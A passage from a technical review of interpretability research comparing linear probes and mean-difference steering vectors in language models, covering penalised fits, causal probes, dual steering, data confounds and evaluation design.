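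### Probing and steering peak in different places

Probing worked best near *λ* = *τ* in all three models and for both concepts, and got worse towards the mean difference, Δ*μ*. Steering was strongest much closer to Δ*μ*, at *λ* between 10*τ* and 316*τ*.

For truthfulness, the direction at *λ* = *τ* had 21% of Δ*μ*'s effect in LLaMA, 25% in Qwen and 64% in Gemma. No intermediate direction clearly beat Δ*μ*. The largest improvement, 9.6% in Qwen, was just below the 10% threshold that Sadeghi and Becker set before running the experiment.

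The mean difference Δ*μ* steered better than the probes for truthfulness, but for sentiment the best probes did about as well, with 99% to 111% of its effect. Some directions between the probes and Δ*μ* had more effect than either. Sadeghi and Becker chose the strongest of these on half of the held-out reviews, and on the other half it had 27% to 56% more effect than Δ*μ*.

The separation of the two peaks is more stable than the ranking of particular directions. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the experiment at ten layers in each model for both concepts. They compared the set of directions within one standard error of the best probe with the corresponding set for steering. The steering set lay closer to Δ*μ* in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, though the two sets overlapped in four of them. The exception was truthfulness at an early LLaMA layer, where adding Δ*μ* didn't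 make true answers more likely.

The count of 59 describes only where the peaks lie, not how often Δ*μ* beat the best probe. For sentiment, the best probe had from 71% to 172% of Δ*μ*'s effect, depending on the layer and model. The 60 combinations share three models and two datasets, so they amount to far fewer than 60 independent tests.

Steering also weakened much more than probing between layers 14 and 28 of LLaMA. The AUROC of truthfulness probes fell only from 0.96 to 0.94, while the steering effect of Δ*μ* fell from 0.33 to 0.01, even though the budget was larger at layer 28.

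Changing the side-effect budget to between a quarter and four times its original size made little difference. The best steering direction stayed at *λ* = 3*τ* or beyond for both concepts in every model. In LLaMA and Qwen, the direction at *λ* = *τ* still had a weak effect on truthfulness, 13% to 27% of the effect of Δ*μ*.

Sadeghi and Becker also tried rotating the activation towards each direction while keeping its length fixed. The peaks stayed apart in the four cases where the rotation could reach the budget. For truthfulness, an intermediate direction now beat Δ*μ* by 73% in LLaMA and 40% in Qwen. Those gains are hard to interpret because how far each activation rotates depends on its angle to the direction. For intermediate directions, the intervention was stronger on the test questions than on the neutral sentences used to set the budget.

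The effects of the two directions differed less for a third concept. Sadeghi and Becker labelled factual questions by whether the model found a correct answer in any of six attempts, then steered towards "unknown". On questions where the model had given inconsistent wrong answers, Δ*μ* increased the share of "I don't know" responses by 44 percentage points in LLaMA, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. The probe direction increased it by 32, 28 and 18 points, and a random direction at the same side effect increased it by 7, 9 and 1. The selected probes used *λ* of at least 3*τ* and up to 32*τ*, so their directions were already part of the way towards Δ*μ*.

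### When the probe and the steering prompt share the same text

In the main experiment, the texts used to estimate the directions differed from the steering prompts. The sentiment directions came from the first 120 words of each review, but the steering prompt contained only 24 words of the review and the phrase "Overall, the experience was". The truthfulness steering prompts included an instruction that the probe texts lacked. A mean difference from one kind of text may fit another kind poorly, which could make an intermediate direction look better than it is.

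Sadeghi and Becker therefore ran a control with matched texts. The table gives steering effects as multiples of Δ*μ*'s effect, so 1.00 means a direction steers as strongly as Δ*μ*. They chose the "best" direction as the one that steered most strongly on half of the held-out texts, then measured its effect on the other half.

| Concept and model | *λ* = *τ*, original texts | *λ* = *τ*, matched texts | Best, original texts | Best, matched texts |
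|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

In all six rows, the steering peak is still closer to Δ*μ* than the probing peak is. With matched texts, sentiment looks much more like truthfulness. The direction at *λ* = *τ* now steers only weakly, and the advantage of an intermediate direction disappears in LLaMA and Gemma and shrinks in Qwen. Much of the sentiment exception therefore seems to come from mismatched texts.

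Two details weaken that conclusion. The matched sentiment probes used much shorter extracts, which made them slightly less accurate, so the control changed the amount of evidence as well as the match. The best sentiment probes were also now at higher values of *λ*, up to 32*τ* in LLaMA. The low figures at *λ* = *τ* are therefore no longer for the best probe, which may well steer better.

In the row for truthfulness in Gemma, the order is reversed. With matched texts, the direction at *λ* = *τ*, which is among the best probes, steers 30% more strongly than Δ*μ*, and the best intermediate direction has 1.87 times Δ*μ*'s effect. This is mainly because removing the instruction weakened Δ*μ* more, reducing its effect from 0.56 to 0.19. The effect at *λ* = *τ* fell from about 0.36 to 0.25.

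Sadeghi and Becker also changed the separator between question and answer when they removed the instruction, so they can't attribute the drop to the instruction alone. Whatever the cause, an accurate probe can steer better than the mean difference from the same texts. A small change to the prompt reversed the ranking in one model.

### Predicting the effect from the cosine

Sadeghi and Becker tested whether simple geometry explains the steering curves. Their prediction assumes that the output responds only to the part of a push that lies along Δ*μ*, and in proportion to it. If *a*_λ is the strength at which a direction reaches the side-effect budget, then

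effect of *w*_λ / effect of Δ*μ* ≈ (*a*_λ / *a*_Δμ) × cos(*w*_λ, Δ*μ*).

The cosine gives the share of the push that lies along Δ*μ*. The ratio of strengths accounts for the harder push that a direction with fewer side effects allows. The only steering measurement the prediction uses is the effect of Δ*μ*, which sets the scale.

Near the best probes, the probe direction's cosine with Δ*μ* was below 0.5, and the budget allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as along Δ*μ*. The extra strength was too small to offset the low cosine, so the formula predicts a weaker effect than Δ*μ*'s. At *λ* = 10*τ*, it predicts 0.74 of Δ*μ*'s effect on truthfulness in LLaMA and 0.79 in Qwen, and the measured values were 0.74 and 0.80.

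The formula can also explain how an intermediate direction changes outputs more than Δ*μ* does. For truthfulness in Qwen at 100*τ*, it predicts an effect 1.11 times that of Δ*μ*, and the measured ratio was 1.12. A cosine can't exceed 1, so the intermediate direction must have been applied at least 11% more strongly within the budget. Shrinking the noisiest components of Δ*μ* apparently reduced the side effect by a larger proportion than the steering effect.

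Under the same assumption, the result depends heavily on how the pushes are scaled. A probe direction with a cosine of 0.3 to Δ*μ* would have 9% of the mean difference's effect with matched probe scores, 30% with pushes of equal length, and 42% with equal side effects, if the probe direction could then be pushed 1.4 times as strongly.

For every model and concept, the predicted and measured curves had a correlation between 0.91 and 1.00 across the 14 directions. A high correlation is easy to get here, because both curves rise from low values near the probe end towards Δ*μ*, and correlation ignores errors in the overall level. The individual values show where the prediction fails.

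In LLaMA, the prediction is too high for the best truthfulness probe, at 0.38 of Δ*μ*'s effect when the measured value was 0.21. The part of the probe direction at right angles to Δ*μ* may push slightly against the true answer. For sentiment, the prediction is too low. At 100*τ*, it is 1.12 in LLaMA and 1.19 in Qwen, but the measured effects were 1.29 and 1.51. Sadeghi and Becker conclude that some of the push at right angles to Δ*μ* also changes sentiment in these models.

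The prediction is worst in Gemma. For truthfulness at 10*τ*, it gives 0.53, while the measured effect was 1.07. Gemma's mean difference is little better than chance as a probe, with an AUROC of 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, yet it steers the model on both. Sadeghi and Becker attribute this to a large component of Δ*μ* that helps with neither probing nor steering. This component lowers the cosine between Δ*μ* and every direction without it, so the formula underestimates the steering effects of those directions.

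The formula also takes the effect of Δ*μ* as given, so it could fit just as well if a confound in Δ*μ* caused most of that effect.

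## Can a probe be fitted or applied so that it steers well?

A probe's direction depends on how it is fitted, so weak steering may be due to the fitting method rather than to probing itself. In several papers from 2026, probes steer much better when they are fitted with a suitable penalty on large weights or restricted to directions that influence the output. They then often steer about as well as the mean difference. But if researchers choose the penalty by how well the resulting probe steers, good steering is no longer an independent test of the probe's direction.

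Some probes may steer weakly because they are poor probes. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) describes removing probe directions from the activations of three models. Two of the probes had validation scores of 0.632 and 0.710, and removing their directions had no effect, even though the lower score was statistically significant. Removing the direction of the third, which scored 0.778, reduced answer flips by 4.8 percentage points. With only three models, other differences between the models could explain this pattern. Low accuracy also can't explain Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness results, because their best probes were accurate but still steered weakly.

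### How an unpenalised fit inflates quiet directions

*Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) studies probes that predict a number, such as a person's year of birth. These are regression probes, whereas most researchers use logistic classifiers on contrast data. The fit minimises the squared prediction error over *n* texts plus *λ* times the sum of the squared weights. This is ordinary least squares when *λ* = 0 and ridge regression when *λ* is positive.

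The effect of *λ* is easiest to see along the principal components of the activations, which are perpendicular directions whose coordinates are uncorrelated across the dataset. Because of this, the fit splits into a separate problem for each component. If *z* is the coordinate along one component and *f* is the target, both measured from their averages, the fit minimises Σ(*wz* − *f*)² + *λw*². Setting the derivative to zero gives

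*w* = cov(*z*, *f*) / (var(*z*) + *λ*/*n*).

Without a penalty, a component with very small variance can get a large weight from a tiny covariance with the target. Even if a component is unrelated to the target, chance alone typically gives it a covariance of about *σ*_z*σ*_f/√*n* in a sample of *n* examples, where *σ*_z and *σ*_f are the standard deviations of the component and the target. Dividing by the component's variance gives a weight of about *σ*_f/(*σ*_z√*n*), which grows without limit as *σ*_z approaches zero.

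Suppose there are 10,000 texts and the target has variance 1. A high-variance component has variance 4 and a real covariance of 1 with the target, so its unpenalised weight is 0.25. A low-variance component has variance 0.0001 and no real relationship to the target, but a chance covariance of about 0.0001 gives it a weight of about 1. The probe now points 76 degrees away from the high-variance component, and a real activation has thousands of components that could add to the error. Predictions are hardly affected, because the low-variance coordinate is typically about 0.01 and so adds only about 0.01 to the score. With a penalty of *λ* = 10,000, the weights become 0.2 and 0.0001, and the probe points almost exactly along the high-variance component.

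This problem is separate from noise cancelling, which turns a discriminant away from the mean difference even with unlimited data. A penalty reduces both. As *λ* grows, the weights become proportional to the covariance between the activations and the target. When the target is a 0/1 label, that covariance is proportional to Δ*μ*, and ridge regression produces the same family of directions that Sadeghi and Becker tested.

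### A toy transformer and birth years

Emneby and colleagues compared three kinds of direction in two models. They fitted an unpenalised probe and a series of ridge probes to predict the target. The third kind came from Distributed Alignment Search, which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until intervening along it changes the output in the desired way, regardless of how well the direction predicts the target.

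The first model was a four-layer transformer that predicts symbols from a random process with three hidden states. An ideal predictor tracks the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. These probabilities, called the belief, can be calculated exactly, and so can the correct prediction for any belief. The researchers shifted the activations until the probe's output matched a new belief, then compared the network's predictions with the correct ones for that belief. The mean squared error between the two is called the intervention loss.

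The researchers gave Llama-2-7B 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" and took activations at the last token of the name. To test a direction, they replaced the component of one person's activation along that direction with the component from another person's activation. If the model uses the direction for birth year, its predicted decade should change to the second person's decade. The intervention loss is the mean squared distance between the predicted decade and the second person's decade.

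| | Unpenalised probe | Ridge probe | Direction learned from interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model, prediction error | 0.00009 | 0.0040 | 0.0032 |
| Toy model, intervention loss | 0.214 | 0.0020 | 0.0019 |
| Toy model, angle to learned direction | 89.8° | 28.9° | 0° |
| Llama, prediction error | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Llama, intervention loss | 13.7 | 7.1 | 6.4 |
| Llama, angle to learned direction | 84.7° | 26.3° | 0° |

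In both models, the unpenalised probe has the lowest prediction error but almost no effect on the output. Its loss of 13.7 in Llama is the same as with no intervention. The ridge probe roughly halves this loss but still gives only partial control. The typical steering error, taken as the square root of the loss, falls from 3.7 decades to 2.7 with the ridge probe, and only to 2.5 with the direction learned from interventions.

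The probes' steering effects differ partly because their swaps differ in size. Swapping two people's components along a direction moves the activation only as far as the two people differ along it. In Llama, the variance is 0.021 along the unpenalised probe and 3.83 along the ridge probe, so a typical swap along the unpenalised probe is about 13 times shorter. Emneby and colleagues chose natural-sized changes because pushing activations to values that never occur can trigger processing the model doesn't normally use. Judging by the angles, even if the swaps were equally long, the unpenalised probe would move the activation only about a tenth as far as the ridge probe along the direction learned from interventions.

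The toy result is an extreme case. A single component with a variance of 10⁻¹⁸ holds 91.5% of the unpenalised probe's squared weight, and variation that small may be little more than rounding error. The dataset contains every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, so sampling noise can't be the cause. Emneby and colleagues don't settle the source of the small covariances.

Held-out testing would have revealed the problem in Llama but not in the toy model. When the researchers fitted the Llama probes on 80% of the prompts, the unpenalised probe's error rose from 0.05 on those prompts to 0.38 on the rest, while the ridge probe's rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. In the toy model, the unpenalised probe predicted about ten times better than the ridge probe on held-out sequences, yet interventions along it did nothing. The held-out comparison covers only these two probes per model, so it doesn't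 show whether a probe fitted with the penalty that gives the best held-out accuracy would also steer well.

Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness results suggest that choosing the penalty by probe accuracy often wouldn't give a direction that steers well, because steering worked best with a much larger penalty than probing did. Accuracy can also be a poor guide because it hardly depends on the penalty. *Detection Without Correction* (2026), a study of hallucination probes, found that changing the penalty setting by a factor of 10,000 changed the AUROC by at most 0.8%, and treats this as a sign that the hallucination direction is robust. But quite different directions can classify the same texts almost equally well. In the example, the quiet component turned the probe by 76 degrees but had little effect on its predictions.

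### Confining the probe to influential directions

A penalty suppresses directions in which activations vary little, but variance may not show how much a direction matters to the later layers. In Llama, the largest principal component had about 6,700 times the variance of the ridge direction, and the ridge probe largely ignored that component. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva instead measure influence on the output directly.

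A matrix *G* measures how far the model's next-token probabilities would move after a small change in the activation. It is calculated from how the change would alter the model's scores for every possible next token. For a small push *v*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new probabilities is about ½*v*ᵀ*Gv*. Most of this sensitivity lies in few directions. The median effective number of dimensions was between 23 and 47 across four models, around 1% of the activation's dimensions. Mean-difference directions had 26% more influence than ordinary probes.

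To build what they call a causal probe, Shafran and Geva averaged *G* over the training texts and kept the 128 directions with the most influence. They then trained a logistic probe, projecting its weights back into the subspace spanned by those directions after each training step. They built probes for 50 concepts and used them to steer the models as the models continued neutral openings such as "The main takeaway is". Another language model scored each continuation for fluency and for how clearly it expressed the concept.

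Median detection accuracy fell from 93.8% for ordinary probes to 90.4% for causal probes, but the median steering score rose by 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama. Because these are logistic probes, the results add evidence that better fitting can improve steering beyond regression. However, causal probes often performed about the same as the mean difference, which needs no influence matrix or training.

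The researchers searched 14 strengths for every method, so stronger steering alone doesn't explain the gain. But a fixed vector is unlikely to be best in every context. For most of the models, the locally best directions for the same concept in two different contexts had a cosine below 0.2. When Shafran and Geva used one context's best direction in another, it kept at most 40% of its alignment with the concept.

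### Why adding a probe may be the wrong operation

A probe turns an activation into a score, while a steering vector changes the activation. Adding a probe to an activation treats the probe and the steering vector as the same kind of object. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) worked out the difference for a model's final layer, where the mathematics is simple, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. The model gives each word *y* a probability proportional to exp(*h*·*γ*(*y*)), where *h* is the final activation and *γ*(*y*) is the word's output vector.

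Suppose that going from "king" to "queen" changes the output vector by (1, 0), and going from "king" to the French "roi" changes it by (1, 1). The log-odds of "queen" against "king" then depend on *h*·(1, 0), so (1, 0) is the right probe for gender. Adding (1, 0) to *h* raises those log-odds by 1, but it also raises the log-odds of "roi" against "king" by 1, so the output becomes more French as well as more female. A steering vector that changes only gender has to be perpendicular to (1, 1), such as (1, −1).

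Park, Choe and Veitch convert the probe into such a vector using what they call a causal inner product. Under this inner product, concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, are at right angles. In practice, they multiply the probe by the inverse covariance of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary. If the vocabulary were just "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine", that covariance would have rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25). Multiplying (1, 0) by its inverse gives (4, −4), which has the required direction.

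If we stretch one entry of every activation tenfold and shrink the same entry of every output vector tenfold, the model's probabilities stay the same. A mean difference stretches along with the activations, so adding it has the same effect. But the probe's weight on that entry has to shrink tenfold to keep its scores unchanged, so adding the probe now has a different effect. The effect of adding a probe therefore depends on a choice of coordinates that doesn't affect the model's probabilities.

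The conversion uses the model's vocabulary rather than the contrast data, but it can't correct a confounded probe. Park and colleagues note that if French text were disproportionately about men, a trained probe could learn that correlation. Their inverse covariance is also only one of many choices that satisfy their conditions. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a later critique, found that the right angles they observed appear practically everywhere, including where they shouldn't, which makes them weak evidence for the geometry.

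In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) replace the fixed conversion with a context-dependent one called dual steering. They weight the output vectors by the model's current next-token probabilities and calculate their covariance *C*. After a small push Δ*h*, the new probabilities diverge from the old ones by about ½Δ*h*ᵀ*C*Δ*h*. Among all small pushes that raise the score of a probe *w* by the same amount, the one that causes the least divergence is proportional to *C*⁻¹*w*. The researchers take a small step in that direction, recalculate *C* and repeat. When the model is nearly certain of the next token, *C* is almost impossible to invert, so they add a constant to its diagonal.

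The exact version of this path provably reaches a given probe score with the least divergence from the original output. If steering only exchanges probability within pairs such as "father" and "mother", it also disturbs everything else as little as possible. When Gemma-3-4B was steered towards third-person verbs on a sentence ending in "to build and", adding the probe directly gave a lot of probability to the unrelated word "to" partway through, whereas dual steering moved probability from "maintain" to "maintains". Across the paper's experiments, dual steering preserved unrelated outputs better. Adding a vector worked best when that vector was a difference between average activations, which is itself a change in activations and so can be added directly.

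At the final layer, *C* is the same matrix as Shafran and Geva's *G*, but the two methods use it in opposite ways. Causal probes keep the directions with the most influence on the output, while dual steering multiplies by the inverse, which favours directions that raise the probe's score with little effect on the output. This makes sense if the probe measures the concept correctly everywhere, as the theorem assumes. But if the probe has spurious weights on directions with little influence, the inverse enlarges them, so a badly fitted probe is a poor starting point for dual steering. The method's results so far also cover only the final layer, while most steering experiments use middle layers.

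### Choosing a probe because it steers

Emneby and colleagues fitted ridge probes with about a dozen penalties and reported the one with the lowest intervention loss. They also chose the layer in Llama by intervention effect and used no separate data for the final test, so the figure of 7.1 is the best result of a search.

Any such result is partly luck. If 13 penalties all steered equally well and their measurement errors were independent, the best would look about 1.7 standard errors better than it really was. Trying each penalty at 32 layers gives 416 combinations and raises this to about 3 standard errors. The real bias is usually smaller, because neighbouring penalties and layers give similar results. Luck is also unlikely to explain a halved loss. Testing on new prompts would remove the bias.

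Steering on new prompts doesn't make the test independent again, however. A researcher who picks a probe for its accuracy and then steers with it may find no effect, but one who tries 416 probes and keeps the one that steers best will report a failure only if none of them works. Success shows that at least one candidate steers well, but it is much weaker evidence that probing would have found that direction without using steering results to choose it.

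Emneby and colleagues reply that selection can't create a direction, because they fitted every candidate for prediction alone. Random directions in a space this large are nearly perpendicular, so choosing from a dozen unrelated candidates is very unlikely to produce an angle of 26 degrees. The predictive fits therefore do contain information about which direction affects the output, but the researchers still needed the intervention results to choose the penalty.

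Causal probes involve milder selection. Shafran and Geva choose the subspace for its influence on any output, without reference to the concept, so this builds in some effect but not necessarily one in the right direction. In another experiment, they calculated which token positions to steer at to most increase the probability of words associated with the concept, and steered only there. This beat steering at random positions in 19 of 20 settings, by 44% on average. The method is useful for control, but they had picked the positions for nearly the same effect they then measured.

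A clean design needs separate data for fitting the direction, choosing the settings and running the final test. The settings include the layer, penalty, subspace, token positions and strength, as well as the prompt wording if researchers tried more than one version. Researchers should fix all of these, and the outcome measure, before looking at the test prompts. Related examples, such as two answers to one question or two prompts about one person, should stay on the same side of a split.

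Papers often separate some of these steps. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) describes fitting a steering direction on 200 TruthfulQA questions and evaluating it on the other 617. This tests the direction on questions it wasn't fitted on, but if a researcher reports the best of several strengths on those 617 questions, the strength has had no independent test. Shafran and Geva handled strength more carefully. They divided their 16 openings into five groups, chose the strength on four and scored it on the fifth, then repeated this for each group.

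Researchers should search for the best comparison direction as they do for the best probe. If they try 13 penalties and 32 layers for the probe, they should at least try all 32 layers for the mean difference. Repeating the search with shuffled labels would show how large an effect selection can produce on its own. Researchers can also make the final test more independent by measuring a different outcome. For example, they could choose a birth-year probe by its effect on the decade the model predicts, then test whether it changes the model's answers about which of two people is older.

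Even a clean data split can miss a mismatch between the probe and steering texts. Sadeghi and Becker fixed their main layer in advance and required a 95% interval that excluded zero on the reviews held out for the final test. Their intermediate sentiment directions passed, but the gain over the mean difference disappeared or shrank once the probe and steering texts matched. The split had guarded against chance results on particular reviews, but no split of that data could have exposed the mismatch, because both halves shared it.

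## When does a steering effect only repeat the difference in the dataset?

A careful data split makes a steering result less likely to be due to chance, but the two sets of texts still differ in the same ways. If they differ in the intended concept and in something else, the mean difference contains both, and either could cause the change in output.

### Two parts in one vector

Suppose the contrast data differ in one concept and one confound, and the model holds each along its own direction, *c* for the concept and *t* for the confound. The mean difference is then

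Δ*μ* = *ac* + *bt*,

where *a* and *b* are the average differences between the two sets in the concept and in the confound. A researcher can compute Δ*μ* but can't see the two parts separately.

For a small push, the output changes roughly in proportion to the push. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the change in the model's output scores as the steering strength times the Jacobian times the steering vector. The Jacobian is a matrix that holds the rate at which each output score changes with each entry of the activation. For a single output measure, such as the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", the matrix reduces to a vector *g*, and

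steering effect ≈ *α* *g*·Δ*μ* = *α*(*a* *s*_c + *b* *s*_t).

Here *s*_c = *g*·*c* is the measure's sensitivity to the concept, and *s*_t = *g*·*t* is its sensitivity to the confound. Steering measures the total effect, but the interpretation of the direction depends on *s*_c alone.

For example, a researcher might write every true statement with one template ("Paris is in France") and every false statement with another ("The country that contains Paris is Italy"). If the change from false to true is one unit of concept and the change from the second template to the first is one unit of template, the mean difference is (1, 1). Swapping the templates gives (1, −1), and using both equally often for true and false statements gives (1, 0). The table shows the effect of adding each vector once in three imaginary models.

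| Contrast data | Mean difference (concept, template) | Output depends only on the concept | Output depends only on the template | Output depends equally on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original templates | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Swapped templates | (1, −1) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Balanced templates | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

With the original templates, all three models show the same effect. The experiment gives one equation, *s*_c + *s*_t = 1, for two unknowns, the sensitivities to the concept and to the template. Sensitivities of 2 and −1 would fit it too. Writing thousands more statements with the same templates makes the estimate of the sum more precise but doesn't separate the two sensitivities. The swapped templates give a second equation, since their effect is *s*_c − *s*_t. Half the sum of the two effects is then *s*_c, and half the difference is *s*_t. Researchers get a second equation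 in the same way when they rebalance or reverse their contrast data.

The confound can affect the direction even if it doesn't match the label perfectly. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in *From Isolation to Entanglement* that no method can separate two completely correlated concepts without extra assumptions, but that a couple of examples that break the correlation make it possible in theory. However, a few such examples remove little of the confound from the mean difference. If 5% of the statements in each class use the other class's template, the average template difference falls only from 1 to 0.9.

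In real contrast data, a confound can make up most of the steering vector. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) describes steering vectors for ten concepts, built from data in which about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics. A mean-shift vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, so about 72% of its squared length lay along topic. It scored 0.306 on steering, compared with 0.565 for a vector from data with natural topic proportions. The score measured the concept, and the topic part didn't help. A confound is mistaken for the concept only when the output measure is sensitive to the confound.

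### How much one steering effect should change our minds

Steering supports an interpretation to the extent that the observed effect is likelier under that interpretation than under its rivals. In terms of odds,

odds after steering = odds before × P(effect | concept) / P(effect | rival).

In the example with the original templates, steering has an effect of 1 whether the model responds to truth or to the template. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so the result doesn't change the odds between the two explanations.

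The effect is still evidence that something in the vector matters to the output. Suppose that before steering, a researcher gives a 40% chance that the output depends on the concept, 30% that it depends on the template and 30% that it depends on neither. The chance of a clear effect is 90% if the output depends on the concept or the template, and 5% if it depends on neither. After seeing a clear effect, the researcher should give 56% to the concept, 42% to the template and 2% to neither. The concept is now more probable only because "neither" is less probable, and the odds of concept to template are still 4 to 3.

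Suppose the researcher then steers with the vector from the swapped templates and the output again moves towards "TRUE". This is evidence against the template explanation, under which the output should move the other way. If the result has a probability of 0.9 under the concept explanation and 0.05 under the others, confidence in the concept explanation rises to 96%. The result is informative because it is much more likely under the concept explanation than under the others, even though the second experiment is no larger or more precise than the first.

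Ruling out "neither" is useful. *Representation Without Control* (2026) argues for adding steering to probing because a model can hold readable information that doesn't affect its behavior. A steering effect is also evidence against the possibility that the probe found the direction by chance in noisy data. In Li and colleagues' experiment, steering with a random direction barely raised the score, while steering with the mean difference raised it much more, which a chance direction would poorly explain.

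A clear steering effect shows that something in Δ*μ* influences the output, but the named concept may still be decodable and unused. In the model that depends only on the template, truth is perfectly decodable from the contrast data and has no influence on the output, yet steering works. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that concept probes often classify accurately while relying heavily on spurious correlates, so probe accuracy can't show that the concept influences the output either.

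### Why a probe and the mean difference tend to agree

Researchers sometimes steer with both the probe weights and the mean difference. The two directions are algebraically related, so they are likely to push the output the same way, and their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

The discriminant is *w* = *Σ*⁻¹Δ*μ*. Its dot product with the mean difference is

*w*·Δ*μ* = Δ*μ*ᵀ*Σ*⁻¹Δ*μ* = Σᵢ *m*ᵢ² / *e*ᵢ,

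where *m*ᵢ is the component of Δ*μ* along the *i*-th principal axis of the within-class covariance and *e*ᵢ is the variance along that axis. (The upright Σᵢ means a sum over the axes.) The variances are positive and so are the squares, apart from any components that are zero. As long as the class averages differ at all, the total is therefore positive, and the discriminant has a positive component along Δ*μ*. A ridge penalty adds *λ* to each variance, which leaves every term positive or zero, so the result also holds for the penalised directions. For the discriminant (5.6, −4.4) in the earlier two-dimensional example, the dot product with (2, 0) is about 11.

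Trained logistic probes don't follow this formula exactly, but a more general result covers them. In a blog post on the mean difference, the research group EleutherAI proves that, for the usual classification losses, any linear predictor that beats the best constant guess has a positive dot product with Δ*μ*. Suppose the dot product were zero or negative. Then the average score of the positive examples would be no higher than that of the negative ones. Because the loss is convex, replacing each score with its class average can't increase the expected loss. Replacing both class averages with the overall average can't increase it either, because the positive examples' scores rise or stay the same and the negative examples' scores fall or stay the same. The resulting constant guess does at least as well as the predictor, which contradicts the assumption that the predictor beats the best constant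 guess.

So any useful probe from the same data can be written as *w* = *k*Δ*μ* + *r*, where Δ*μ* is the mean difference, *k* is positive and *r* is perpendicular to Δ*μ*. To first order, adding *w* changes the output by *k* times the effect of Δ*μ*, plus the effect of *r*. If *r* has little effect, the probe must push the output the same way as Δ*μ*, whatever Δ*μ* represents. Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness results for LLaMA and Qwen come close to this case, since each direction's cosine with Δ*μ* explained much of how strongly it steered.

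Agreement in sign is therefore weak extra evidence. Once steering with the mean difference has worked, steering with the probe is likely to have an effect of the same sign, whether the concept or the confound explains the first result. A large effect of *r* could reverse the sign, which would be surprising enough to deserve investigation. In the original templates, the confound follows the label exactly and the remaining variation is equal in all directions, so the probe also points along (1, 1) and steering with it repeats the first experiment.

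EleutherAI also proves that the mean difference is the safest vector to add when the researcher doesn't know which direction the model uses. Suppose the model relies on a different concept that correlates with the researcher's labels. The theorem assumes only that the best linear predictor of this concept also predicts the labels better than a constant would. Adding Δ*μ* then always raises that predictor's score. Adding a vector that isn't a positive multiple of Δ*μ* would lower the score of at least one predictor that meets this condition.

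This helps explain why mean differences steer so dependably, which is useful to anyone who only wants to change the output. But it also makes steering a poor test of what the labels mean. The theorem was meant to cover mislabelled concepts, such as a truth dataset biased by human misconceptions, so we should expect steering to succeed even when the researchers have named the wrong concept.

### What the test shares with the contrast data

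"Same data" can mean that the steering test reuses the examples, the template or the output measure. A test that changes one of these may still reuse the others.

Shared examples are the easiest overlap to deal with, because some can be held out. Two steps of one analysis can also overlap by drawing on the same activations. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, repeated Li and colleagues' truthfulness experiment in Alpaca and compared 16 attention heads chosen by probe accuracy with randomly chosen sets of 16. With mean-difference steering, the probe-chosen heads did much better. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the model handles truthfulness in those heads, because, as Wang and Veitch point out, both the choice of heads and the steering vectors "use statistics of the same activations". A head on which probes do badly may also give a noisy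 steering vector, and then it would steer badly even if the model used that head for truthfulness.

To get around this, they used pairs of truthful and untruthful answers to train the best edit they could find for each set of heads. The random heads then often did as well as the probe-chosen ones. Of the 24 heads they edited individually, five matched the results of fine-tuning throughout the model, and none of those five had high probe accuracy. These experiments concern where to intervene, not what a direction means, and a trained edit is more flexible than a fixed vector because its strength adapts to the activation. The experiments still show how two steps that use the same activations can support each other without adding much evidence.

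If the examples in a dataset share a template, a held-out split will contain it too, so the researcher has to write new texts. New contrast data can change *a* and *b*, the amounts of concept and confound in the vector. Changing only the test prompts leaves the vector the same but can change the sensitivities *s*_c and *s*_t. If the output on the new prompts doesn't respond to the old template difference, any remaining effect has to come from something else in the vector.

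The output measure and the contrast data may overlap in their answer words. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) studied a one-billion-parameter Llama model that had to decide whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. The model answered "entailment" every time, so it failed every contradiction, such as "Alice is married to Bob" followed by "Alice is married to Alice". The researchers built a steering vector from the average activations on successes and failures. The successes were almost all entailment problems and the failures almost all contradictions, so contrasting success with failure also contrasted the two labels.

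Yuan and Vlachos's steering vector mostly made the word "contradiction" more likely, rather than improving the model's reasoning. Steering raised accuracy on the contradictions from 0% to 100%, but the same vector lowered accuracy on entailment problems from 99.6% to 40.4%, with 298 false "contradiction" answers in a sample of 500. Adding the vector only at the final label token gave the full gain on contradictions, while adding it only during the model's written reasoning gave none.

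The main result comes from a single small model, and the paper's text and its table of steering strengths are inconsistent about the effect of weaker steering. Taken literally, the formula for the vector (successes minus failures) gives a direction towards entailment problems, but steering pushed the answers the opposite way. The general problem doesn't depend on these details. If a model's failures all belong to one class, testing whether steering corrects them can't show whether the model reasons better or just favours that class's label.

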